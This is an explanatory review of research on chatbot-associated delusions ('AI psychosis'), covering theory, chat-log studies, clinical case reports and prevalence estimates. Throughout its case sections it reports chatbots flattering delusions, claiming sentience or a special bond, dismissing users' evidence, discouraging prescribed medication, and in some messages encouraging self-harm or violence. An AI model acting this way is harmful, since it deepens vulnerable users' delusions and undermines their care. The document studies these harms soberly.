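In *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (May 2026), Nielsen and Osler argue that focusing on false beliefs misses a deeper change. They call it "existential drift", a gradual change in a person's whole sense of what is real and ordinary. Morrin's group had already used the term "epistemic drift" for a gradual loss of confidence in shared reality or accepted knowledge.

The idea comes from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies the structure of experience. Its founder, Edmund Husserl, used the word "lifeworld" for the world as people find it in daily life, already familiar and meaningful. Someone who walks into a kitchen sees a chair to sit on, without first forming a belief about an object with four legs. Husserl thought that even this simple experience implicitly involves other people, because to see a chair as real is partly to take for granted that others could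 see it too. Their perspectives can add to one's own or contradict it, which helps people keep a shared world.

Nielsen and Osler argue that a chatbot can seem to offer another perspective without having one. In epistemic drift, the widow whose radio played her wedding song would come to believe that her husband had chosen it. In existential drift, a flickering lamp would strike her as a possible message before she had formed any opinion about it, and her sister's remark about old wiring would seem irrelevant to her. She might hold few definite false beliefs, but anything in her house could seem like a sign.

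Nielsen and Osler suggest two forms the drift could take, though they describe both as speculative. Some people would feel a growing tension between the world they share with the chatbot and the one around them. Others wouldn't notice anything, because people normally realize they are losing touch when they feel isolated, and the chatbot's company would hide that isolation. The widow might feel less alone than she had in months.

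Cults and conspiracy groups can also draw people into an unusual view of the world, but their members have lives and perceptions of their own and may disagree or leave. In an interview for Nautilus' *Why You’re More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026), Osler adds that sharing a delusion with other people usually takes a lot of effort or bad luck, whereas she carries Claude in her pocket, and that the user is always at the centre of a conversation with a chatbot. Nielsen and Osler therefore say that user and chatbot could be seen as forming a "self-world", with no real community in it.

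Existential drift need not be a delusion or an illness. The widow may still see how odd her house full of signs would look to her sister. According to Nielsen and Osler, people in psychosis can no longer step outside their own view in this way, although severe drift is hard to distinguish from psychosis. Nielsen and Osler think that psychosis would probably also require some predisposition, and that for most users the chatbot is only one voice among many.

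For the same reason, they are wary of defining psychosis as a failure of reality testing, a phrase that suggests someone who checks an idea against the world and gets the wrong result. In their view, the change is in the background that makes some things seem worth checking and others obvious. The lamp already looks like a message to the widow, so she doesn't test whether it is one.

This is a plausible description of how a delusion might feel, but it is hard to test. Researchers can count statements of belief in chat logs far more easily than they can detect a change in what feels ordinary to the user. Repeated, detailed interviews with heavy users might show whether existential drift happens, and whether it comes before the false beliefs or follows from them.

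### Is it really a shared delusion?

A chatbot can act as a second witness even if it has no beliefs to share, because the user only has to experience its replies as agreement. Most of the researchers who write about chatbots sharing beliefs agree that chatbots don't have any. Dohnány and colleagues speak of a chatbot's "belief" only as shorthand, and Osler's theory doesn't need the word. Otto's notebook has no beliefs either, but it can still be part of how he remembers.

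The objection is less serious because remembering that the chatbot is a program doesn't always break the effect, though it may for many people. Sarai told Chail outright that it was a robot, and he went on believing that they would meet after death.

Another problem with the comparison to folie à deux is that there is no second sufferer. Nielsen and Osler think the phrase is more figurative than accurate. It implies that the program is psychotic, and it ignores Lasègue and Falret's distinction between the "insanity" of the person who starts the delusion and the mere "absurdity" of the one who adopts it. A chatbot isn't insane, and "absurdity" greatly understates the condition of some users.

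*Speaking to no one* defends the comparison by treating folie à deux as a kind of relationship. In this view, a close tie, unequal influence and isolation from people who might correct the delusion can sustain it even when only one party can believe it. The defence fits the conditions Lasègue and Falret described, since a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night may meet most of them.

The comparison with shared delusion works less well for the two roles. Chail had the delusions first, so he would be the primary and Sarai the secondary. The secondary is supposed to recover after separation. In a sense a chatbot does recover when someone opens a new conversation without stored memory, but this doesn't help the person. Chail spent about two months in custody and hospital, presumably without the app, before he began antipsychotic medication. The three male figures he had also been seeing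 disappeared during that time, but Sarai disappeared only after he started the medication.

If the chatbot had introduced the delusion, the user would be closer to the secondary in a traditional shared delusion, and separation might help more. The comparison is therefore useful mainly as a reminder to ask whether the user or the chatbot introduced the idea. It is not evidence that taking away the phone will cure the patient.

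A sceptic could also say that "distributed" adds nothing to "influenced". A newspaper can persuade someone of a falsehood without becoming part of his mind, and perhaps Sarai influenced Chail in the same way. The chat record fits both descriptions, but what happens when the chatbot is gone might help decide between them. A delusion that really spanned the two of them should change when one is missing, much as Otto would forget the museum's address if he lost his notebook. Chail's belief in Sarai seems to have survived, which favours "influenced". Osler could reply that distribution comes in degrees and that by then Chail's delusion no longer depended much on the app, but this would make the theory difficult to refute, because it could accommodate either outcome.

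Osler argues that the practical point holds even if readers reject the theory. Chatbots that only supply and confirm false information can still change how people understand themselves and what they take to be real. People who feel cut off from others may still be especially drawn to that confirmation. Studying one false answer at a time would miss this change, because it happens over a long exchange in which the user supplies many of the errors.

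She also doubts that better fact-checking will solve the problem, because to be useful a chatbot has to accept some of what people say about their lives without checking it. If she told Claude that she was nervous about tomorrow's presentation, she wouldn't want it to ask whether she had checked her calendar.

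## What chat logs and case reports show

The explanations so far suggest that a lonely or troubled person typically finds comfort in a chatbot, comes back, hears mostly agreement, and has fewer people around who might object. Researchers can check this pattern against real cases because many users kept their transcripts, doctors have written up a few patients, and a support group has collected reports from users and their families. Some cases fit the pattern closely, but in others the user started with office work or a question about physics, or was already ill.

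### The chat logs of 19 users

The most detailed record is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, published in March 2026 by Jared Moore's group at Stanford University. It analyzes 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many of the participants came from the Human Line Project, a support group for such people, and some had already told their stories to the press. One person contributed 121,415 messages and another only 125. Where the files include the model's name, it is usually GPT-4o. Mehta and colleagues used almost the same logs, and the DelusionEval test by Moore and colleagues draws on similar ones.

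The researchers drew up 28 labels for what messages might contain, such as expressions of isolation or claims that the chatbot is sentient. A language model scored every message for every relevant label. To check its accuracy, seven of the researchers judged 560 messages without seeing the model's answers, with three people judging each message. The model missed only 8 of the 191 messages that most raters thought fit the label being checked, but it flagged 116 that most raters thought did not fit, so its counts are more likely to be too high than too low.

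The table gives some of the rates, averaged across the 19 users so the heaviest users don't dominate. The last column shows how many of the flagged messages in the check were confirmed by most raters.

| Label | Average share of that side's messages | Flagged messages confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| User expresses isolation | 1.6% | 9 of 10 |
| User expresses romantic interest | 5.8% | 9 of 12 |
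| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot claims a unique connection with the user | 7.7% | 7 of 11 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

The figure for sentience looks fairly reliable. All 19 users at some point wrote as if the chatbot had feelings or awareness, and Moore told Stanford University (2026), "People are really believing the AI." The figure for grand significance is the highest in the table but the least reliable. Some messages clearly fit the label, such as one telling a user, "You birthed the age of conscious emergence." But the raters rejected the label for most of the messages they checked and often disagreed with each other, so the true share could be well below 37.5%.

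The chatbots showed some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages, but that figure includes ordinary encouragement and restating what the user has just said, which chatbots also do in harmless conversations. The researchers had no logs from similar users who came to no harm, so they couldn't tell how unusual these conversations were. In one conversation about whether the chatbot was sentient, the user brought it articles and the opinions of people they had asked as evidence that it was not. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that their discovery had put them in danger.

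### Affection and long conversations

When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to express it in the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. All 19 logs contain at least one user message that the model labelled romantic, but only 15 contain five or more. The paper gives both numbers, but 15 is safer because the label was wrong in a quarter of the checks.

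After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations also continued for more than twice as long, on average, as they did after other messages at the same relative point. Claims of sentience by the chatbot had a weaker but still clear link to longer conversations.

Affection may keep people talking, but this calculation can't show that it does. A message halfway through a conversation has more messages after it only if the whole conversation is longer. So the finding is that affectionate messages occur in longer conversations, which would also be true if people grew affectionate because they had been talking for hours. The analysis also didn't adjust for differences between users. Some of the link could come from one person who liked long romantic conversations and another who asked short questions about physics. The researchers say that these topics might either promote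 heavy use or result from it.

In the three messages after expressing romantic interest, users endorsed delusions less than half as often as usual. This may be partly because the definition of a delusion excludes sexual role-play unless the user also states a delusion outright. The researchers also noticed two fairly distinct groups. Some users treated the chatbot as a partner in fantastical discoveries, while others had a love affair with it. Comfort and affection were the main attraction for the second group, but less obviously for the first.

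### What the logs reveal about isolation

Of the 19 users, 16 expressed isolation in at least five messages, though only 1.6% of all users' messages did so. The share could be this low even if loneliness drives the process, because the label covered only explicit statements of feeling alone, misunderstood or cut off in the present. Few people would say such a thing often, even if they felt it all day. Merely mentioning living alone or having been lonely in the past did not count.

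Chatbots told 17 of the 19 users, at least five times each, that they had a special connection with them compared with other people. One promised to keep speaking the user's truth "even if no one else listens". For someone who already feels misunderstood, this is comforting, but it is also a reason to discount everyone else. The counts can't show whether users felt isolated before the delusions began or because of them. For example, a man may first feel misunderstood when his family laughs at his theory of the universe.

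The logs contain 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts or a wish to harm themselves, and 82 in which they expressed violent thoughts about others. The researchers confirmed them all by hand. After the suicidal or self-harm messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time. After the violent messages, it discouraged violence 16.7% of the time and encouraged or facilitated it 33.3% of the time. One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouraging or facilitating violence, but the published summary gives 33.3%.

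These percentages describe very few people. Only three users wrote five or more suicidal messages, and two wrote five or more violent ones. The labels for messages in which the chatbot encouraged violence or self-harm were also unreliable. Raters confirmed 3 of 10 flagged messages in each category, though even those few are a serious finding. One of the 19 users died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

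The paper also summarizes each of the 19 users' stories in a few sentences, and only three or four start with personal troubles or mental health. One of these users discussed such problems with the chatbot and came to regard it as all-knowing and sacred. Another user asked for career advice, came to use the chatbot as the main place to think things over, and was eventually planning a wedding with one of its characters. A third spent so long writing a screenplay that they fell in love with a character the chatbot was playing. These last two users became emotionally attached after starting with a practical task. The summaries are too short to rule out loneliness at the start, and a lonely person who asks for help with a screenplay may not mention having nobody to talk to.

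### Spirals that began with work or curiosity

For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who felt they had been through such a spiral. Participants often began with practical tasks, such as productivity or creative work, and drifted into emotional support, role-play or intense collaboration. One described using the chatbot "as a resource tool" until "that turned into some emotional venting". Several came to believe the chatbot was alive or sentient, and some formed romantic attachments they had not been looking for.

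*Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, a conference poster, draws on interviews of 60 to 90 minutes each with people recruited from an online community for those with such experiences. It quotes someone who called the chatbot a "shortcut to being remembered, and to be seen, and to be discovered". Wanting to be seen is an emotional need, but it isn't quite a need for comfort. A person who feels overlooked may be more excited to hear that their idea is brilliant than to get sympathy for a bad day, and the same agreeable chatbot can offer either praise or sympathy.

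Two of the best-known cases began in this practical way. Chandra and colleagues open their paper with Eugene Torres, an accountant who started using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025 and came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, told NPR that he had used ChatGPT for "random queries". *AI chatbots upended their lives. They found support from each other* (Bond, 2026) describes him as a regular user before the spring of 2025.

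Brooks, who was 47 and had no psychiatric history, then began discussing thought experiments with ChatGPT. According to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, in *The Rise of “AI Psychosis”*, he came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula that would change the world. He kept asking whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times. Once, when he asked if it was just hyping him up, it replied that it was not and praised the scope and originality of what he had built.

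Brooks kept asking, in plain language, whether what he believed was real, but he made the mistake of asking the same source each time, so fifty answers gave him little more information than one. ChatGPT also comforted him, but only late in the conversation, after the spiral had caused him distress. When his discovery got no response, ChatGPT told him that he was suffering from "impact trauma", not delusion, and said, "You don't need confirmation, you need reconnection."

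The same article describes a case that fits the expected course much better. "Allyson", a 29-year-old mother of two with no psychiatric history, asked ChatGPT for marriage advice in March 2025. She then asked whether it could reach other planes of existence, as people try to do with a Ouija board, and it replied that "guardians" were responding. She came to believe that one of them, Kael, was her true partner. By April she and her husband had physically fought, and they later divorced.

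Even here, an unhappy marriage explains only why she was talking to the chatbot. The delusion began with a question about spirits. Jutla and colleagues took these accounts from news reports and court papers, and caution that a user with no recorded psychiatric history may still have had an unnoticed vulnerability. They think most reported cases are better explained by the chatbot amplifying an existing idea than by it creating a delusion from nothing.

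### The woman looking for her brother

Doctors can examine a patient, take a history and sometimes read the chat log. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman called Ms A. UCSF (2026), the university hospital that treated her, says this is probably the first clinically described case of AI-associated psychosis in a peer-reviewed journal. An earlier report described a patient who became psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion, but the bromide was the immediate cause.

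Ms A worked in medicine and understood language models well from her studies and her job. She had depression, anxiety and ADHD, for which she took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate, but had never been psychotic or manic. After what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she began using GPT-4o. She asked it some mundane questions and others about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. She wondered whether he had made an AI copy of himself and meant her to find it.

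She stayed up another night to pursue this, giving the chatbot more details about her brother and telling it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace him and that nobody could have downloaded his full consciousness. But it also produced a long list of traces he had left online, and said that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging that could let her talk to something that felt real. As she became more convinced, it told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

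Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and talking fast, with delusions that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. She recovered with antipsychotic medication and went home after a week.

Grief was clearly part of what drew her to the chatbot, but she also brought a strange hope with her. The reply about resurrection tools mattered because it turned that hope into a practical project. The crisis developed over a couple of sleepless nights, rather than through a gradual shift from comfort to dependence. Her knowledge of how language models work did not protect her.

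Three months later she became psychotic again. Her doctor had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, she had slept little because of air travel, and she was using ChatGPT heavily. ChatGPT was now running on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". She again held the belief about her brother, and she also believed that ChatGPT was taking over her phone, though this time the chatbot had given her little encouragement. Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that this supports the view that chatbots play a more coincidental role. But they conclude from the logs before her first admission that ChatGPT clearly helped the original delusions to form.

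Both episodes followed lost sleep and stimulant use, but the chatbot gave much encouragement only in the first. Such encouragement was evidently not necessary the second time, though the comparison is imperfect because a delusion may return more easily than it first develops. Amandeep Jutla, who was not involved in the patient's care, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause.

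### A replacement friend

The case of a 13-year-old British girl more closely fits the pattern of a lonely person turning to a chatbot for company. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports that her parents brought her to hospital after seven days of cold symptoms, confusion, bizarre behaviour and no sleep. She had delusions of grandeur, believed that others could hear her thoughts, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. When her parents took her phone, they found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months.

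She had been lonely, and other children had bullied her. She later said she used to spend five hours a night talking to the chatbot, which was "like a replacement friend". Her first questions were factual, and the exchanges then became emotional. The chatbot falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, it suggested that she had supernatural powers.

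Those replies match her grandiose beliefs and even the voices of her ancestors, so the chatbot probably contributed to what she believed. It is much less certain that it made her ill. She probably had a viral infection, she was drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks, and mood disorders ran in her family. She had also been anxious and depressed before, with suicidal thoughts, and was under pressure at school. Her mania cleared during three weeks of treatment at home, but depression followed about two months after she first came to hospital, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. She might have developed a serious mood disorder that year even without the chatbot.

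Her lost sleep is hard to classify. Insomnia is a common symptom of mania and can also help bring it on, which would make it an alternative explanation. But if talking to the chatbot kept her awake, lost sleep could be one of the ways the chatbot harmed her. The published account doesn't give enough detail about timing to distinguish these possibilities.

### Noah and the missed doses

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes another patient, a 19-year-old man whose delusions came before his heavy chatbot use. He had a history of social anxiety and already believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic. After six weeks he had hardly improved, and he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot he called Noah.

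He told a peer-support worker that Noah was "the only person that understands me". When he worried about his medication, Noah repeatedly agreed that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses. The chatbot seems to have helped keep him ill by gaining enough of his trust to compete with his doctors, though, as with Jaswant Singh Chail, its influence can't explain where the delusion came from.

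His team moved him to a long-acting injection, so skipped pills no longer mattered, and helped him use the chatbot less and join a social anxiety group. Over about three months his beliefs weakened, and he became disappointed that Noah had misled him. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas note that he was most stable when he kept to the injections, which supports their view that missed medication was a large part of the problem. They accept that he may also have skipped doses for other reasons, such as not believing he was ill. They describe the case only briefly and don't mention anyone reading the chat log.

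The doctors in a fourth case did have a log. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. He slept about five hours in six nights. He turned to ChatGPT to help him make sense of the drug experience, and it told him he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness".

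When he asked what mania was, ChatGPT said that mania usually involves a loss of insight and that he was showing strength by checking. By that reasoning, asking whether he was manic was evidence that he wasn't. ChatGPT gave some sensible advice, including to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan. But it also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic the emergency department had prescribed, and he cited its advice when he refused the drug.

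Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his illness and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The chatbot's effect on his treatment is easier to establish, because its advice is in the transcript and he gave it as a reason. He later wrote that he had trusted AI because it had been reliable at home and at work for years. He began to feel attached only as the conversation went on. Brooks's trust may also have grown out of ordinary usefulness.

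### What 185 reports add

Case reports describe one person at a time, but Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 185 reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. The reports were submitted through the Human Line Project's website between August 2025 and February 2026. After the researchers removed duplicates and reports with too little detail, 95 remained from people who said chatbots had harmed their mental health and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded each report.

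Companionship was the most commonly reported reason for using a chatbot (37 reports, 20.0%), followed by creativity or leisure (36, 19.5%) and emotional support or mental health (34, 18.4%), but the differences are too small for the order to mean much. At most about 38% of reports mentioned companionship or emotional support. The other users may also have wanted comfort, since the form for relatives and friends didn't ask why the person used a chatbot, and a reason appears only if the writer happened to mention one.

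The raters found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 reports (55.1%). Among these, 56.9% involved grandiose beliefs and 34.3% persecutory ones. Of the 102 reports, 50 (49.0%) also described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. Chatbots may have done so in more cases, since a short account written months later may leave out what the chatbot said. The raters also found delusions hard to identify from such accounts. Before a third person settled their disagreements, they gave the same answer in 70.8% of cases, which is only moderate agreement after accounting for chance.

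About 84% of relatives and friends described social isolation, compared with 31% of the users themselves, and 60% described a loss of insight, compared with 22% of users. Users may not recognise a delusion while they are in it, or feel isolated while absorbed in a chatbot, as Nielsen and Osler's account of existential drift would predict. But relatives may also be more likely to report the worst cases, and their form included a direct question about whether the person had withdrawn from real-world relationships, which would tend to raise the isolation figure.

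Belief in a conscious AI was the most common theme, appearing in 46.1% of the reports with delusions. Some of its lead may come from the same form, which asked whether the person had said that the AI was conscious, alive or real, but had no similar question about religion or scientific discoveries. The chat logs are independent evidence for the theme, but not for its exact rank.

Earlier mental illness appeared in 32.4% of reports, but the true rate is probably higher. Among people writing about themselves, 54.7% mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 8.9% of those writing about someone else, whose form didn't ask about diagnoses. The reports therefore don't show that two-thirds of those affected had been healthy.

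### Who comes forward

Etienne Brisson, who founded the Human Line Project, told Michigan Public (2026) that he began by searching Reddit for people with similar experiences and messaged about 25 of them in the first week. Around ten replied, and six described a death or a hospital stay. Because he was looking for cases of harm, that figure of roughly 60% can't be used to estimate how often chatbot users die or are hospitalized. The percentages from the 185 reports have the same limitation, though they look more like ordinary survey results.

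People had no reason to fill in the form if they had confided in a chatbot and felt better, if it had talked them out of a suspicion, or if they still believed in their discovery. Those who did fill it in had already decided that the chatbot was to blame, which may have affected what they remembered. Morrin and colleagues say their findings are an early warning, not evidence of how often harm occurs or what causes it. Brisson is one of the paper's authors, and two others receive research funding from OpenAI for separate work.

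Selected cases can still settle some questions. One authentic transcript is enough to prove that a chatbot can tell a manic patient he is not ill, or dismiss evidence that a user relays from friends. Several cases together can suggest warning signs, such as lost sleep, secrecy, or relying on the chatbot to judge everyone else's opinions. Cases can also refute rules that are too simple. Those of Torres and Brooks, for example, are hard to reconcile with the idea that every spiral begins with a need for comfort.

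Agreement between the collections is weaker support than it appears, because the same person could have given an interview, donated a chat log and filled in the form. The Human Line Project provided the 185 reports and put Moore's group in touch with participants, and Yang and colleagues also recruited from an online community of people who had been through such spirals. The project removed names before sharing the reports, so any overlap is hard to find.

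To estimate how common these cases are, researchers need a group of people who were not brought together by the harm. Hospital records are one option. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* reports that 28 of 215,712 patients receiving mental health care met the researchers' definition of AI psychosis.

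## How often it happens, to whom, and whether the chatbot is the cause

The study that found those 28 patients comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Clinicians there had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), so Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the centre's records to count them. The 28 were 0.013% of its mental health patients, or about one in 7,700.

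### The Vanderbilt patients

The records run from 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's release, to April 2026. The researchers searched notes from about 578,000 visits for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", then kept only patients with a diagnosis of psychosis. That left 73 people. An earlier version of the study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, explains that three raters read the notes and sorted these patients into groups:

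- 28 had "AI psychosis", which meant that using a chatbot seemed to have made their symptoms worse.
- 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes did not mention any chatbot use.
- 17 had used a chatbot for something harmless, such as finding recipes.

In the AI psychosis group, 17 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 8 (29%) of the patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 3 (18%) of the patients whose chatbot use was harmless. Лищук (2026), in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, also reports that the groups did not differ significantly in past psychiatric admissions, prescriptions or suicide attempts, but that the patients with AI psychosis were younger.

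The difference in first episodes could partly reflect how doctors take notes. Lee (2026) points out in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* that patients in a first episode may have longer initial interviews, which would make their chatbot use more likely to be recorded. Longer interviews should also reveal more harmless use, but a doctor trying to explain a new illness has more reason to write down a night spent talking to ChatGPT than a request for a recipe.

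The raters also assigned the chatbot one of four roles, using a scheme by the Harvard psychiatrist John Torous and two co-authors:

| Role | What the chatbot did | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | Worsened existing symptoms by reinforcing distorted ideas | 18 (64%) |
| Object | Became the focus of the delusion | 6 (21%) |
| Catalyst | Set off symptoms in someone who had been well | 3 (11%) |
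| Co-author | Developed a harmful story with the patient over repeated exchanges | 1 or none |

Accounts of the study differ on whether the last patient was a co-author case or fitted no role. Either way, the role closest to co-construction hardly appears. That may be because doctors' notes are a poor place to look for it. A doctor might record that a patient believed ChatGPT had chosen him, but only a transcript would show whether he or the chatbot suggested it first.

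At least 7 of the 18 amplifier cases were in a first episode, since only 11 of the 28 patients in the study were not. Torous's definition of "amplifier" refers to people with a documented history of psychosis or delusions, but in these patients the existing symptoms were probably the beginning of the same episode. The raters had to judge from notes, often written in a crisis, whether a patient's suspicions had started before or during the conversations. Nobody has clinically validated the rating system, and the study covers a single medical centre.

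### Why records may miss cases

The notes mention a patient's chatbot use only if the patient brought it up or somebody asked, and a clinician then thought it worth recording. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, reports that some patients mention using a chatbot but not what they told it. A doctor might therefore record that a man "uses ChatGPT" without learning that it has been helping him look for hidden messages in his neighbour's bins. The notes also leave out people who never sought treatment.

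The raters may also have blamed the chatbot for deterioration that would have happened anyway. But missed cases are probably the larger problem, because so few clinicians asked about chatbots early in the study.

Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. If cases had arrived at a steady rate, around 16 would have fallen in that period, which covers about 57% of the study. The researchers note that the rise coincided with GPT-4o's known sycophancy, but chatbot use was also growing quickly. ChatGPT alone grew from about 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to 800 million later that year. Press coverage from 2025 onwards would also have led more doctors to ask about chatbot use. The search term "ChatGPT" matched only 15 of the 28 patients, so GPT-4o may have had nothing to do with many of the others. A fall in cases per user after less sycophantic models replaced GPT-4o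 would be stronger evidence that it contributed to the rise.

### The Danish records

Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard did a similar search in Denmark. They took the records of 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025, and looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested. Of more than ten million notes, 181 contained one of these words. They concerned 126 patients, and the researchers agreed that the notes on 38 of them were compatible with harm from a chatbot.

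Delusions were the most common problem, with 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm with 6 and eating disorders with 5. Mania and several other categories had fewer than 5 each. The test for harm was broad, requiring only that the chatbot had potentially contributed, and it included patients who used one to count calories obsessively or ask about suicide methods. According to the notes, 32 patients also used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely, and 20 used them for practical tasks.

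The search would have missed any note that mentioned only "AI", Claude or Replika. In Neuroscience News' *Chatbots Can Worsen Delusions and Mania*, Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg". He also says that the number of notes describing possible harm rose over time, probably in part because staff became more aware of chatbots. Growing awareness may also have contributed to the rise at Vanderbilt.

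### OpenAI's estimate

Developers can look for signs of illness in users' conversations. Au Yeung and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimates from October 2025. In a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15%, or 1.2 million, had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. No outside group has validated these figures.

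The estimate for psychosis and mania does not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Among 800 million users, many will have a psychotic or bipolar illness for reasons unrelated to chatbots, and some will show signs of it to anyone they talk to. Converting the weekly figure to a yearly one also requires knowing how often the same people reappear. The yearly total would be 560,000 if the same people showed signs every week, and about 29 million if they were different people each week.

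Emotional reliance is harder to count because there is no agreed point at which it becomes a problem. Karthik Sarma, one of the doctors who reported the case of Ms A, is developing a questionnaire with colleagues, according to UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* Its questions include whether people prefer the chatbot's company to that of family and friends, and whether they feel it understands them better than anyone else. Sarma says that no single answer is necessarily a problem, but a combination may be.

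The rates look comparable because they are all small percentages, but they measure different things:

| Source | People included | What counts as a case | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt | Mental health patients | Psychosis that chatbot use seemed to worsen | Over three years | 0.013% |
| Central Denmark, delusions only | Psychiatric patients | Delusions to which a chatbot may have contributed | Nearly three years | 0.02% |
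| Central Denmark, all harms | Psychiatric patients | Any symptoms to which a chatbot may have contributed | Nearly three years | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in conversation | One week | 0.07% |

The two figures of 0.07% match by coincidence. One is the share of patients whose doctors happened to write about a chatbot, and the other is the share of users whose messages looked abnormal to OpenAI. Neither measures a heavy user's risk of developing a delusion they would otherwise have avoided. To estimate that risk, researchers would need to know how many people use chatbots just as heavily without coming to harm, and how often similar people become ill without chatbots.

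### Who seems more vulnerable

The best evidence concerns people in the early stages of psychosis, although it rests mainly on the 17 first-episode patients at Vanderbilt. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that such people are "hungry for answers" because their new experiences confuse them. A woman who has begun to feel that strangers are watching her wants to know why, and a chatbot will offer an explanation at once. The Savvy Gamer's *Is AI Causing Psychosis?* describes a supporting 2026 survey in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, in which young adults at elevated risk of psychosis were more likely to report delusion-related interactions with chatbots. But the survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether the odd ideas or the conversations came first.

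Age may explain some of the pattern. Psychosis often begins in early adulthood, and younger adults are much more likely than older ones to confide in chatbots. A disproportionate number of first-episode patients would therefore be regular users even if chatbots had no effect on them. Sex seems to matter less, since men made up 68% of Vanderbilt's AI psychosis group and 66% of all 73 patients.

Østergaard says chatbots are risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and urges caution. The evidence on mania comes mostly from case reports and the few Danish patients. People who are manic sleep little and talk a lot, so they might spend all night with a chatbot even if it did them no harm. Sarma compares this to a patient whose frequent showers during manic episodes are an early sign of the mania but don't cause it.

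Lost sleep and drug use also recur in the case reports. Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse* interviews Keith Sakata, a San Francisco psychiatrist who described 12 patients admitted to hospital with severe psychosis after obsessive chatbot use. Many had other risk factors, including earlier mental illness, drug use, pregnancy and infection. The patient in *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) also had a substance-induced psychosis. Because drugs or lost sleep can bring on psychosis alone, such cases can't show whether a chatbot adds to the danger. Researchers would need to compare these patients with people who had taken the same drugs or lost as much sleep, but had not been talking to a chatbot.

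*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises the opinion of Matcheri Keshavan and colleagues, who count among the vulnerable people who are socially isolated, tend to dismiss contrary evidence, or find deep significance in neutral events. These are reasonable inferences from older research on psychosis, but they are not measurements of what happens to chatbot users.

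The same is true of "jumping to conclusions". Psychologists usually test for it by drawing coloured beads from one of two jars and asking people to say when they know which jar the beads came from. People with delusions are more likely than others to decide after only one or two beads. Dohnány and colleagues think this habit contributes to the loop between user and chatbot. Insecure attachment has even less direct support. Research by Refoua and colleagues suggests that it makes people more inclined to rely on AI, but that doesn't show it makes them more likely to become deluded.

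Torous adds some warning signs in how people use a chatbot: conversations of thousands of messages, a belief that the chatbot is sentient, and perhaps speaking to it aloud instead of typing. He takes these from public reports of harm, so they may be signs of a delusion that has already begun.

### Trigger, amplifier or new content

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers 119 articles and finds several proposed links between chatbots and delusions. The main disagreement is about what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot.

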